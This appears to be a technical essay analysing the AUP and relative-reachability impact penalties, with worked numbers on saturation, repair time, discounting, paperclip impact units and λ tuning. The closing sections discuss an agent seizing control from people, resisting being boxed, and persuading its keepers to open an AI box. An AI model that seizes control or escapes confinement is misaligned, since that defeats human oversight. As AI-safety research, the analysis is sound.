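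The agent must also be able to reach the remaining outcomes, or rebuild the lost ones after some delay. An explosion that flattens a city may leave a robot thousands of outcomes if the robot and its tools are intact, but could leave it hardly any if the blast tears off its arms. In the table, an agent reduced to a single outcome receives a penalty of 0.335, and an agent that switches itself off receives the full 0.67. The penalty is therefore much more sensitive to harm the agent suffers than to harm it does to others. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which applies a related kind of safeguard to harm done to someone in an agent's care, draws the same contrast, describing AUP as protecting futures that are "the agent's own options".

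### Planning well and having the means

"Capable" can mean that an agent is good at planning or that it has the physical means to carry out its plans, and these two kinds of capability affect the penalty differently.

Attainable utility is, by definition, what the best possible plan would achieve. It depends on the agent's body, tools, surroundings and available time, but not on whether the agent could find that plan. Two robots with identical bodies in identical rooms have the same attainable utilities, even if one plans far better than the other.

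In practice, the penalty has to use a learned estimate, as it did when Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, and that estimate does reflect the agent's skill. Suppose a robot could bring about a million outcomes but has so far discovered how to reach only ten. It would estimate its attainable utility at about 0.91, and the penalty for an action that ruled out five of the ten would be 0.056. After more training, it discovers the rest. If the same action rules out half of the million, the penalty is now 0.0000007, although the robot's body, the room and the damage are the same. A penalty that worked during early training could therefore fade without any change to the formula.

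Planning skill alone does not stop the penalty from registering destruction. When an agent has only a few states to choose from, a better plan cannot find a substitute for what was lost. In the Options level, for example, even a perfect planner has no move that frees a crate from a corner. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents that had a perfect model of each level, and the one with the full AUP penalty passed all five.

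An agent with great means but little skill will tend to be more cautious than the definition requires, because it underestimates how well it could recover. Saturation shows up in the computed penalty when the agent has both the means and the skill. An agent's means can also be greater than they look. By the definition, a program that can only send messages can attain whatever the best possible messages could bring about. Its true attainable utilities could be close to the ceiling long before it can find those messages, and its estimates would rise towards them as it improved.

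### Goals about air molecules

Real auxiliary goals may or may not offer abundant substitutes, depending on what they reward, but randomly drawn goals probably would. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, raised a closely related worry in 2019. Her top concern about impact measures was that, in the real world, things nobody cares about would dominate them, such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. A random goal gives a random reward to each complete state of the world. Most differences between complete states are in details like these, so Krakovna expected random goals mostly to reward particular configurations of air molecules.

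Such goals are easy to satisfy in a ruined world because it still contains air. Suppose the air in a room has 500,000 distinguishable arrangements and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes a million states. An agent that could arrange the air at will could bring about any of them. Breaking the vase leaves it the 500,000 states in which the vase is broken, and one of those will almost always score nearly as well as the best of the original million. The second row of the table shows this case, with a loss of 0.0000007. Smashing ten vases would cause a larger loss, but with a realistic number of air arrangements it would still be negligible.

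No present agent can place air molecules where it wants them, but the objection also applies to these weaker agents, for a different reason. If the air moves by itself, the agent can attain only the average score over all the arrangements the air might take. With a million equally likely arrangements, that average is very nearly 1/2 for a random goal, whether the vase is whole or broken. Breaking the vase then lowers attainable utility by only about 0.00016. This is not saturation, because attainable utility is far below its maximum, but it gives the agent just as little reason to spare the vase.

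Krakovna considered making the agent unable to perceive irrelevant details, so that states differing only in their air molecules would look the same to it. But people also find some important things hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room, and designers may not want the agent to miss those too. She thought it might be better to choose auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of things people care about. The impact measure would then depend on human values, but she thought this could still be easier than teaching an agent those values in full.

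Turner replied that this misread the proposal. *Towards a New Impact Measure* had already said that "Impact isn't about particle positions", and its goals score sequences of the agent's actions and observations instead of states of the world. He thought the content of the goals mattered little for advanced agents, because an agent that gains or loses power becomes better or worse at achieving almost any goal, even an arbitrary one. His example used goals that are random weighted sums of the pixels the agent sees. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, an agent whose goal penalizes yellow can look at another part of the room, so the harmless paint hardly affects the measure.

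Defining goals over pixels answers Krakovna's complaint about molecules, since a goal about pixels does not depend on anything the agent cannot see. It works less well against saturation, because an agent that has reduced the wall to rubble can achieve the goal just as well by looking elsewhere. The argument from power has a similar weakness. In the random-goal example, an agent that goes from ten outcomes to a million raises its attainable utility by 0.091, and the penalty registers the gain. If it goes from a million to a trillion, the rise is less than 0.000001. Near the ceiling, becoming vastly more powerful adds as little to the penalty as destroying half of what the agent could reach. The penalty still registers shutdown in full, so the argument holds for the loss of nearly all power but for little else.

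After the exchange, Krakovna concluded that irrelevant detail leaves an attainable utility measure unaffected only if the designers define its goals on a description of the world that omits it. For example, if the colour of a vase does not matter, the description should not distinguish green vases from blue ones. A modified form of relative reachability could meet the same condition.

A coarser description reduces the number of outcomes, and so the number of substitutes, but not always by enough. Suppose a description records only whether each of ten valuable objects is whole or broken, which leaves 1,024 possible patterns. If each auxiliary goal gives every pattern its own random score, breaking one object halves the number of patterns, and the agent loses 0.00065. If each goal instead scores the objects separately and averages the scores, the agent loses 0.017, about 26 times as much, because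 the other nine objects can't make up for the broken one.

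## A machine the agent can rebuild in minutes

Even when nothing else can replace a broken object, a capable agent may be able to repair it. The agent's attainable utility then falls only by the reward it would miss during the repair, so the penalty is also close to zero if the repair would be quick.

As an illustration, let each step last one minute, and let an auxiliary goal give a reward of 1 for every step on which a particular machine works. If the agent leaves the machine alone, it can attain the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), which rescales to 1. If it wrecks the machine and would need *d* steps to repair it, it can earn nothing for *d* steps and 1 per step after that:

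γ^d + γ^(d+1) + γ^(d+2) + … = γ^d / (1 − γ).

Rescaled attainable utility after the damage is therefore γ^d, and the loss is 1 − γ^d, the largest the bound on reversible changes permits. If this is the only auxiliary goal, the scaled penalty is also 1 − γ^d, because total attainable utility under inaction rescales to 1.

| Time the agent needs for the repair | Loss at γ = 0.5 | Loss at γ = 0.996 | Loss at γ = 0.9999 |
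|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 minutes | almost 100% | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 minutes | almost 100% | 98% | 9.5% |
| No repair possible | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Faster repair and greater patience both shrink the penalty, even though the damage to the machine is the same. At γ = 0.996, an agent that needs 1,000 minutes to rebuild the machine loses 98% of its attainable utility by wrecking it. An agent that needs ten minutes loses 3.9%, or 0.1% if γ is 0.9999.

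The penalty deters the agent only if it exceeds what the agent gains from the damage. Suppose scrap metal from the machine would raise the agent's task reward from 1 to 1.01. With λ = 0.67 and a ten-minute repair, the penalty is 0.026 at γ = 0.996, so the agent leaves the machine alone. At γ = 0.9999, the penalty is 0.0007, so the agent scraps the machine.

Patience makes little difference if the damage only saves time, because a patient agent also gains less from finishing early. Saving *k* steps is worth roughly k(1 − γ), and the penalty is roughly λd(1 − γ), so the agent does the damage when *k* is greater than roughly λd. With λ = 0.67 and a ten-minute repair, it wrecks the machine for any shortcut that saves seven minutes or more. With a one-minute repair, it would wreck the machine to save a single minute.

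### Repairs the agent never makes

The penalty depends on how fast the agent could rebuild the machine, not on whether it does. If the agent leaves the machine broken and the owner waits six weeks for a replacement, the owner loses six weeks of production, no matter how quickly the agent could have rebuilt it.

AUP can even discourage the repair. It compares every action with doing nothing from the current state, and once the machine is broken, doing nothing leaves it broken. Each minute of repair brings the agent a minute closer to having a working machine, which raises attainable utility, and AUP penalizes increases. At γ = 0.996, the scaled penalty is about 0.4% per minute, or 4% for the whole repair. An agent that breaks the machine and fixes it therefore incurs about twice the penalty of one that breaks it and leaves it broken.

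Krakovna described a similar problem on AXRP in 2021. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so this baseline penalizes the agent for closing it, even if the wind might knock things over inside. By then she no longer thought the baseline was a good choice, but she hadn't found a satisfactory replacement.

The penalty also doesn't account for how repair times add up. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, each with its own auxiliary goal, and the agent wrecks them all. The attainable utility for each goal is what the agent could get if it dropped everything else and repaired that one machine, which takes ten minutes. Each goal therefore loses 3.9% of its attainable utility at γ = 0.996, and so does the total across all goals. Repairing the whole factory would take 1,000 minutes, so a single goal that gave a reward only while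 all 100 machines worked would lose 98%.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to whole states of the world. Their measure, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. When chance plays no part, the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* is

R(x; y) = γᵣ^N,

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* by the fastest route. The discount factor γᵣ is separate from the one the agent uses for its task. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty for being in state *s*, when inaction would have led to *s′*, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

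d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state *y*. Gains count as zero.

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the state that inaction would have led to. But some tasks require an irreversible change, and one such change puts this measure at its maximum. The agent then has no reason to avoid further damage, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls a "what the hell effect". Averaging over all states avoids this. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, so the room has four possible states. If the agent breaks one vase for good, it can no longer reach two of the four states, and with γᵣ = 1 the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 3/4. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

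Each state here acts like an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the world is in exactly that state. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the rescaled attainable utility of such a goal is γᵣ^N. This is the same formula as for the broken machine, except that N is the number of steps needed to reach the state instead of the number needed to repair the machine.

When each outcome has its own goal that rewards only that outcome, the goals do not saturate if the damage is permanent. If the agent destroys half of its million possible outcomes, attainable utility falls from nearly 1 to 0 for half of the goals. The scaled penalty is then about 0.5, and with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.335 of its reward. When each goal scored every outcome at random, the same destruction lowered attainable utility by only about a millionth.

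If the agent can restore the destroyed outcomes, the penalty nearly disappears. With a ten-step repair and γᵣ = 0.996, each of those outcomes becomes ten steps more distant and loses at most 3.9% of its value. The average loss over all million goals is at most about 2%. On AXRP, Filan asked Krakovna what happens if the agent can fix the vase. She replied that states with an intact vase are still less reachable than if the agent had gone around it, because the repair takes time. TheLOSS of reachability is smaller for a faster agent.

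In the undiscounted version, where γᵣ = 1, reachability is the probability that the agent can get to the state, however long it takes. This version penalizes only irreversible changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent could rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without penalty, because it could put the vase back. It therefore had no reason to undo the rescue afterwards, even when the penalty was measured against a world in which it had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that the discounted measure approaches the undiscounted one as γᵣ approaches 1. If an agent could eventually rebuild anything, its undiscounted penalty would be zero for any act of destruction.

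### The bucket of water

Whether an agent can restore something depends on what counts as the same thing. A rebuilt machine differs from the old one in many small ways. For large environments, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving partial credit for reaching a similar state, but someone still has to define similarity.

In *Reversible changes* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that this definition has to draw on human values. In his thought experiment, a robot can reach its destination fastest by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about the rough quantity of water, the robot can undo the change by dipping the bucket back in. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of work, and getting the original molecules back is impossible.

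Armstrong points out that the bucket might hold ordinary water, water that someone has carefully balanced for an industrial process, or the last bath water of someone's late husband. If refilling the bucket takes one step and rebalancing the salts takes 100, the repair formula with γ = 0.996 shows that the kick removes 0.4% of attainable utility for a goal that needs only water, 33% for one that needs the balanced salts, and 100% for one that needs that particular bath water. A measure that ignores human values can't distinguish these cases. Always avoiding the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because nearly every action causes a large irreversible loss for some possible goal, and an agent that avoided all such losses could do almost nothing.

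In the comments under the post, Michael Cohen suggested that AUP might get some of this right without any information about human preferences. For most goals that use the water, kicking the bucket sets the agent back by roughly the effort needed to recreate the contents, so spilling a salt mixture that is hard to make would get a larger penalty than spilling one that is easy to make. But the agent needs less effort to recreate the contents as it becomes more capable. The argument also doesn't cover the bath water, since the agent could easily produce water with the same composition.

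Krakovna answered that the penalty weight can express how much the task matters compared with the bucket. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, for example, the designers should set a low weight so that it kicks the bucket. She added that designers can express how much the bucket itself matters by putting weights on particular states or auxiliary goals, and that the agent might infer those weights from how people have already arranged the world. As with the air molecules, she was willing to let the measure draw on some human values. Armstrong agreed, and said that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

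Adjusting the penalty weight, λ, cannot do this alone. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each unit of waste by mass. One reaction produces a little toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. With a high λ, the system keeps the plant shut, and with a low λ, it may choose the toxic reaction. No value of λ makes it prefer the harmless reaction, because λ scales both penalties by the same factor.

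Weights on auxiliary goals can distinguish the two kinds of waste, or the two kinds of water, but they do not slow repairs. If the normalizer uses the same weights, the scaled penalty for damage cannot exceed the largest proportional loss on any single goal. Even with all the weight on one machine that the agent can rebuild in ten minutes, the penalty for wrecking it is 3.9% at γ = 0.996. Weights help more with the bath water if the goal specifies the original water, which no repair can restore.

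Turner thought the framing was wrong. Overman and Bayati describe AUP as a way of encouraging reversible behaviour, but Turner wrote under the post that AUP "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". In his view, the aim is to stop the agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get it to do what they want. He expected a reasonably farsighted AUP agent to walk around the bucket because kicking it would disturb most attainable utilities. Armstrong answered that the robot will sometimes have to kick the bucket, and only human preferences determine when. Krakovna pointed out that Armstrong and Turner had little to disagree about if designers choose AUP's auxiliary goals using human preferences, but if they don't, AUP could give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket as for an ordinary one. Turner called this a cogent summary but said a deeper disagreement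 remained about what an impact measure needs to do.

The speed of repair affects the penalty even if reversibility is not the aim. *Towards a New Impact Measure* gives two reasons why turning the planet into paperclips counts as high impact: it would take a while to undo, and the agent would never get the energy back. A faster agent would undo the damage sooner. The lost energy would still count toward the penalty, but only for auxiliary goals that the agent could not fully achieve without it.

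### No value of γ suits both movement and repair

Designers could try to enlarge the penalty for damage that the agent can repair quickly by lowering the discount factor for the auxiliary goals. This also enlarges the penalty for harmless movement, as it did in the gridworlds. If a goal rewards the agent for standing on one square, stepping off it is like damage that takes one step to repair. At γ = 0.5, that step reduces the goal's attainable utility by 50%. Wrecking a machine that takes ten steps to repair reduces the attainable utility of a goal that depends on the machine by 99.9%, which is only about twice as much.

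A higher γ separates the two actions better. The loss from a *d*-step repair, divided by the loss from a single step aside, is

(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1).

For a ten-step repair, this ratio is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 9.8 at γ = 0.996. It can't reach ten, because each of the *d* terms after the first is less than 1. As the agent gets faster, *d* falls and so does the ratio. If the agent can rebuild the machine in one step, the penalty for wrecking it is no larger than the penalty for stepping aside. A value of γ that designers chose for a slow agent may therefore stop working after an upgrade.

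At a high γ both losses are small, so the designers would have to raise λ to compensate. At γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67, the penalty for damage that takes ten steps to repair is 0.026. Keeping that penalty the same at γ = 0.9999 would require a λ of about 26. But permanent losses do not shrink as γ rises, and a λ above 1 was already enough to keep Turner and colleagues' gridworld agent out of its goal square. With λ = 26, an agent would turn down a task worth 1 if completing it permanently reduced its attainable utility by 4%, even if the reduction came from a necessary step, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

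## An agent with perfect control over matter, and the paperclip as a unit of impact

An agent that kept getting faster at repairs would eventually be able to undo anything in a single step. No real agent will get that far, but the case is a useful test. *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (Yudkowsky, 2016) asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the program would then cause a disaster, Yudkowsky counts that as a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to become so powerful. He compares it to rocket software that would blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up. NASA would call this a major bug even if the next alignment were a century away, because it means the code handles some general case wrongly. Designers also can't reliably put an upper limit on what an advanced agent can do, so Yudkowsky doesn't want safety to depend on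 such a limit.

An impact measure fails the "Omni Test" if an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe could have a large influence on the future without the measure registering a high impact. AUP fails this test if it divides the penalty by total attainable utility. For such an agent, every auxiliary goal is completely saturated, so the penalty is zero even for levelling a city.

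*Towards a New Impact Measure* concludes that its own version of AUP passes the test. The raw penalty is still zero in this case, but this version divides it by the penalty for making a paperclip, which is also zero.

### A budget counted in paperclips

The 2018 design uses every goal that a computer program could score as an auxiliary goal. Each goal assigns a score from 0 to 1 to a sequence of actions and observations, and an agent that has been switched off scores 0. Goals that need longer programs get less weight. Attainable utility is the best score the agent can expect over a fixed number of future steps, without discounting. No real system could consider every goal, and the post treats this as an ideal to approximate.

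To get a normalizer, the designers build a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. At every step the agent works out the raw penalty for sending that signal. This is the impact unit. The agent then maximizes

task score − (sum of raw penalties) / (B × impact unit),

where B is a budget that the designers choose. B does the same job as 1/λ, so a larger budget means a weaker penalty. The task score can't exceed 1, which means that the agent will never choose an action with a scaled penalty above 1, because doing nothing would be better. Over a period that the designers set, such as 100 years, the agent can therefore cause at most B paperclips' worth of impact.

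The post gives a small example with B = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5. An agent can knock over a bucket, which paints a square of floor, or enter a closet through a one-way door. Four auxiliary goals are weighted equally: the square is painted, the square is unpainted, the agent is in the closet, and the agent is outside it. Knocking over the bucket puts one goal out of reach, so the raw penalty is 0.25 and the scaled penalty is 0.5. If the task is to paint the square, the agent scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it knocks over the bucket. Entering the closet puts two goals out of reach, painting the square and staying outside, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the agent gets no reward.

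An agent could loosen this limit by making the paperclip more disruptive, since a larger unit makes every other impact smaller by comparison. The design therefore adds a penalty of 1.01, just above the highest possible task score, to any action the agent expects to raise the unit. The designers can also calculate the unit as the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar actions, and then use the smallest non-zero unit the agent has ever calculated. The unit should then be no larger than the true impact of a paperclip.

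If the unit is zero, dividing by it is impossible, so the design gives the 1.01 penalty to every action except inaction. A lemma in the post applies this rule to an agent that is certain it will be shut down before the period ends, whatever it does. Its attainable utilities at the end are all zero, so the long-term unit is zero and the agent does nothing. The post suggests that the agent should also signal when this happens, so that people can take it offline.

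The omnipotent agent triggers the same rule. Turner takes perfect control to mean that the agent can turn any configuration of the universe into any other without losing that power. All effects are then reversible, and making a paperclip changes none of the agent's attainable utilities. Even if the agent rearranged the universe to get a perfect task score of 1, it would end up with −0.01 under the rule, while inaction scores at least 0.

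Turner calls this result trivial and unrepresentative of how the agent would generally behave. It holds only because the unit is exactly zero. Suppose an agent is slightly less than omnipotent, so that making a paperclip sets it back by one step on every goal. Levelling a city also sets it back by one step, because it can rebuild the city in one step. Both actions then have a penalty of one impact unit, and with a budget of ten the agent could level several cities for a good enough task score. Dividing by the paperclip's penalty doesn't deter destruction that the agent can undo this quickly.

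### Destroying half of a million outcomes

The impact unit works much better when the agent has many substitutes for what it destroys. In the earlier example, an agent with N possible outcomes could attain N/(N + 1) on an average random goal. Suppose that the reference action, making a paperclip, uses up one outcome. The impact unit is then

1/N − 1/(N + 1) = 1/(N(N + 1)).

If some other action leaves only M of the N outcomes, dividing its loss by this unit gives a penalty of

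N(N − M)/(M + 1) impact units.

| Outcomes before | Outcomes after | Loss ÷ total attainable utility | Loss in impact units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.083 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0 (switched off) | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.000000000001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.000001 | about 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0 (switched off) | 1 | 1 trillion |

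Destroying half of the outcomes counts as about 8 impact units when there are ten outcomes and about a million units when there are a million. Near the ceiling, the loss from the destruction becomes very small, but the loss from the paperclip shrinks even faster. Gains in power also register again, since going from a million outcomes to a trillion counts as about a million units.

Turner's example of a very capable agent has a solar system's worth of computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He expects the penalties to stay roughly the same because the agent keeps recalculating the unit. It would have the same budget as before, though it might make several times as many paperclips by using the budget more efficiently. In the table, this holds for small actions, since using up one outcome carries a penalty of one unit for both agents. For large actions, the penalty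 becomes much stricter as the agent's options grow. Turner also predicts that AUP will be less robust for less intelligent agents, which may not see how their abilities are connected, and fully robust at some point before human level.

Much depends on the assumption that a paperclip uses up exactly one outcome. If it used up a fixed share of the outcomes, such as one in a thousand, destroying half would count as about 1,000 units of impact whether the agent had a thousand outcomes or a million.

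### One part in a trillion

For the agent with a million outcomes, the impact unit is about 10⁻¹², while attainable utility runs from 0 to 1. An agent that learns its attainable utilities from experience will make errors far larger than this unit. Suppose it typically misjudges each change in attainable utility by a millionth. The paperclip then appears to have an impact of about a millionth, a million times its true impact. Destroying half of the outcomes has a true impact of about a millionth, which may appear to be one or two millionths with the error added. The agent would count the destruction as one or two paperclips instead of a million, so the penalty would again be tiny.

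Adding more auxiliary goals would not average out these errors, because in a sum of absolute values an overestimate on one goal can't cancel an underestimate on another.

Using the smallest unit ever calculated can cause the opposite problem. If one estimate comes out near 10⁻¹², the agent keeps dividing by it, while its errors about other actions are still around a millionth. A harmless step could then look as bad as making a million paperclips, and the agent would do nothing. Rounding can have the same effect. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer that stored attainable utilities in this format would usually find no difference between making the paperclip and doing nothing. The unit would then be exactly zero, and the agent would stop. 64-bit numbers can store the difference, but the agent would still have to estimate it accurately.

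According to the post, small denominators are usually a bad idea, but this one should be fine because it should shrink along with the impacts it scales. That is reasonable for exact values, but there is no reason to expect errors in the estimates to shrink at the same rate.

Designers could instead keep dividing by total attainable utility and raise λ. Within a single state, this has the same effect, so it magnifies the errors just as much. The designers would also have to find the right λ themselves.

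### Lowering λ until the agent is useful

To find λ, the designers would start with a high value and lower it, as Turner and colleagues suggested. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already described this procedure for a penalty on changes to the world, and did not think it especially safe. Designers might take a million small steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range and produce dangerous behaviour. There might also be no safe range. If people notice that the AI has done anything at all, the news could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so an AI that foresaw this would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

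The gridworld results were more encouraging. In the Options level, Turner and colleagues saw side effects begin only when λ became small. *Towards a New Impact Measure* had already proposed starting with a small budget and raising it slowly. It warned that nobody knows which new plans a larger budget allows until they try it, and it accepted a critic's point that greedy people could easily abuse the procedure by raising the budget too far.

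Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), later worked out in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* when a sudden jump into danger is impossible. The post gives each plan a utility *u*, which measures how well it does the task, and an impact *I*. The agent picks the plan with the highest *u* − λ*I*. As λ falls, the agent switches to a plan with more impact once the extra utility exceeds λ times the extra impact.

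The post illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn earns $20 in one hour and a newspaper route earns $45 in four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but it earns only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, so someone should choose it only if their time is worth less than $8.33 an hour. In the same way, an agent first takes the utility that requires the least impact per unit, and as λ falls it accepts more and more impact for each further gain.

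Now suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the designers would be satisfied with any plan that scores between *u*_low and *u*_high. These reasonable plans have an impact of at most *I*_r, and every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least *I*_c. As the designers lower λ, the agent will choose a reasonable plan before it could choose a catastrophic one if

(*I*_c / *I*_r) × (*u*_high − *u*_low) > 1.

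The left-hand side also gives the size of the safety margin. In the post's example, catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility, so the margin is 10 × 0.3 = 3.

For example, suppose reasonable plans score between 0.4 and 0.7 and have an impact of at most 1, while catastrophes have an impact of at least 10. Once λ is below 0.3, the best reasonable plan is worth more than 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 after the penalty, so it beats every plan that scores below 0.4. A catastrophe scores at most 1, so its value after the penalty is negative as long as λ is above 0.1. The designers can therefore lower λ from 0.3 to 0.1, a factor of three, before a catastrophe becomes possible. A sharper version of the theorem compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead of with inaction, which raises the factor to 4.5 in this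 example.

The margin is a ratio, so it doesn't tell designers where to begin. Starting at λ = 1 could be disastrous if impacts are very small numbers. The post suggests setting 1/λ to the impact of one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. If that starting point is safe, the designers could not jump over a threefold margin, because the first increase doubles 1/λ and later ones raise it by smaller proportions.

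In the comments, Donald Hobson worried about a plan with enormous impact and even greater utility, and preferred a hard limit on impact to a trade-off between the two. Turner answered that utility is bounded between 0 and 1, so no plan can be good enough to outweigh an arbitrarily large penalty.

The theorem's condition depends on the ratio between two impacts, which stays the same if both shrink by the same factor. Suppose the agent with a million outcomes has a careful plan that uses up 1% of them and a destructive plan that uses up half. The destructive plan has about 99 times the impact, which is easily enough to meet the condition if the agent knows both impacts exactly. With errors of a millionth, the measured ratio may be 2 or less, and 2 × 0.3 is only 0.6, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If an agent can rebuild a city in one step, destroying the city sets it back by only that step.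 If a reasonable plan also sets it back by one step, the ratio is 1 and the condition fails even with exact values.

TurnTrout leaves open whether a given impact measure puts catastrophes ten times further away than reasonable plans. TurnTrout says people will have to argue for this informally, but considers that better than hoping the penalty is severe enough.

### Why λ needs retuning when the agent improves

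The theorem covers a fixed set of plans, but a more capable agent has new plans, and the impacts of its old ones change. Suppose the careful plan earns 0.9 on the task and uses up 1% of the agent's outcomes, while the destructive plan earns 1 and uses up half. The penalty works when the agent prefers the careful plan to both destruction and inaction. The table gives the range of λ in which the penalty works for each normalizer, assuming the agent makes no errors.

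| The agent divides the penalty by | Range with 1,000 outcomes | Range with 1,000,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Total attainable utility | 101 to 89,000 | 101,000 to 89 million |
| A reference action that uses up one outcome | 0.0001 to 0.089 | 0.0000001 to 0.000089 |
| A reference action that uses up 0.1% of outcomes | 0.0001 to 0.089 | 0.0001 to 0.089 |

With total attainable utility as the normalizer, no λ works for both agents. Any λ that works for the agent with a thousand outcomes is too small for the agent with a million, which would choose the destructive plan. If the reference action uses up one outcome, again no λ works for both, but the error is safer because a λ that works for the weaker agent is too large for the stronger one, which would do nothing.

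The designers can keep the same λ as the agent improves only if the reference action always uses up the same share of the agent's outcomes. Making a paperclip probably wouldn't, because it takes a much smaller share of a solar system's energy than of a factory's. After each upgrade, the designers would have to reset λ to a very large value and lower it again. If the agent improves while it is working, they may not know when to do this.

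### Rohin Shah's objection that the agent would do nothing

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had a more basic complaint about the 2018 design. He commented under the post that it wasn't clear the agent could do anything useful. Turner had listed the properties a good impact measure should have, and Shah pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would have all of them except being a natural concept. He wanted usefulness added to the list.

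In Shah's example, people understand and accept the agent's reference action, but any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch it off. Shutdown removes all of the agent's attainable utility, so even a slight change in the probability of shutdown can have a large measured impact. For the agent with a million outcomes, shutdown counts as a trillion units of impact. An action that raises the chance of shutdown by one in a billion counts as about 1,000 units, the same as making 1,000 paperclips. For the agent with ten outcomes, the same change counts as a ten-millionth of a unit.

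He also thought the safeguards would make matters worse. Taking the smallest of 50 reference penalties makes the agent even stricter. The extra penalty on any action expected to raise the impact unit might rule out about half of all actions, since a typical action is as likely to raise the unit as to lower it. Turner called this last objection a great point.

Turner replied to the main complaint that he had focused on ensuring the design allowed nothing bad, and that he didn't think relaxing it safely would be too hard. He was undecided about the shutdown example. He reasoned that an action people approve of should hardly change the chance that they switch the agent off, so the penalty might steer the agent towards actions they like, but he granted that it could also be too restrictive. He added that nobody had yet named a goal that an AUP agent could not pursue in some low-impact way.

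Shah tentatively suggested, as an example task, designing a robot to care for elderly people. He thought an AUP agent either couldn't do this or, if the penalty were loose enough to permit it, could also carry out a catastrophic plan for some other goal. More generally, he doubted that any impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. He said he had not proved this, but wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why the argument didn't apply to it. Turner thought it far too early to conclude that no such measure exists, since he was just one person and had spent two months on the design. In 2020 he proposed a different denominator for the penalty.

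## A boxed superintelligence and the penalty rescaled in 2020

In 2018, a commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* described a saturated agent, though not by that name. Suppose an agent realises that it could almost certainly seize control from people whenever it wanted, and so could achieve almost any goal. It also expects people to put it in a box soon, leaving it able to do far less. The commenter asked whether AUP would penalize the agent more for seizing control or for going into the box.

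Turner answered that seizing control would get the larger penalty, because AUP compares every action with doing nothing. If the agent ends up in the box by default, going in adds no penalty and preventing it adds a large one. But the commenter pointed out that an agent that does nothing for one step can still seize control on the next, so its attainable utilities are very high either way. Seizing control now might lower them slightly by permanently closing off some possibilities, or raise them slightly by giving the agent control sooner. If the two effects balanced, the penalty could be arbitrarily small.

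Turner replied that the two effects would not cancel, because each goal either gains or loses and the penalty adds up the sizes of the changes. He also thought that gaining a step was far from trivial in a design that measures impact in paperclips. Suppose the designers look a million steps ahead, and each goal's score is the share of those steps the agent spends in control. Seizing control one step sooner raises each score by a millionth. If the agent would need a hundredth of a step to replace the energy in a paperclip, the seizure counts as 100 paperclips. The time spent making the paperclip doesn't count, because doing nothing also takes a step. But if replacing the energy took a full step, the seizure would count as only one paperclip.

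Turner also replied that the 2018 design makes a second comparison at the end of the plan and uses the larger of the two penalties. By then, an agent that did nothing is in the box, and one that tried and failed to seize control has been switched off. The commenter objected that the difference between a boxed agent and a deactivated one might also be small. Turner answered that a deactivated agent can attain exactly 0, so the difference is everything the boxed agent could still attain, and even 0.1 would be an enormous number of paperclips. If the attempt succeeded, the comparison would be between an agent outside the box and one inside it, and he expected that difference to be large too.

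### How little a box takes away

That last answer assumes that an AI box, a sealed system for containing a dangerous AI, perhaps with only a text channel to its keepers, greatly reduces what the agent can attain. But in February 2020, when Turner set out to adapt AUP to superhuman agents, he took the main lesson of the debate about AI boxing to be that confinement barely reduces what a superintelligence could attain if it acted optimally.

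This follows from the definition if the best possible messages would persuade someone to open the box, because the box then only delays the agent. If persuasion took a day and the designers looked ten years ahead, the agent would lose one day in 3,650, or about 0.03% of what it could attain. Turner asked whether anything short of shutdown ever significantly changes such an agent's optimal power.

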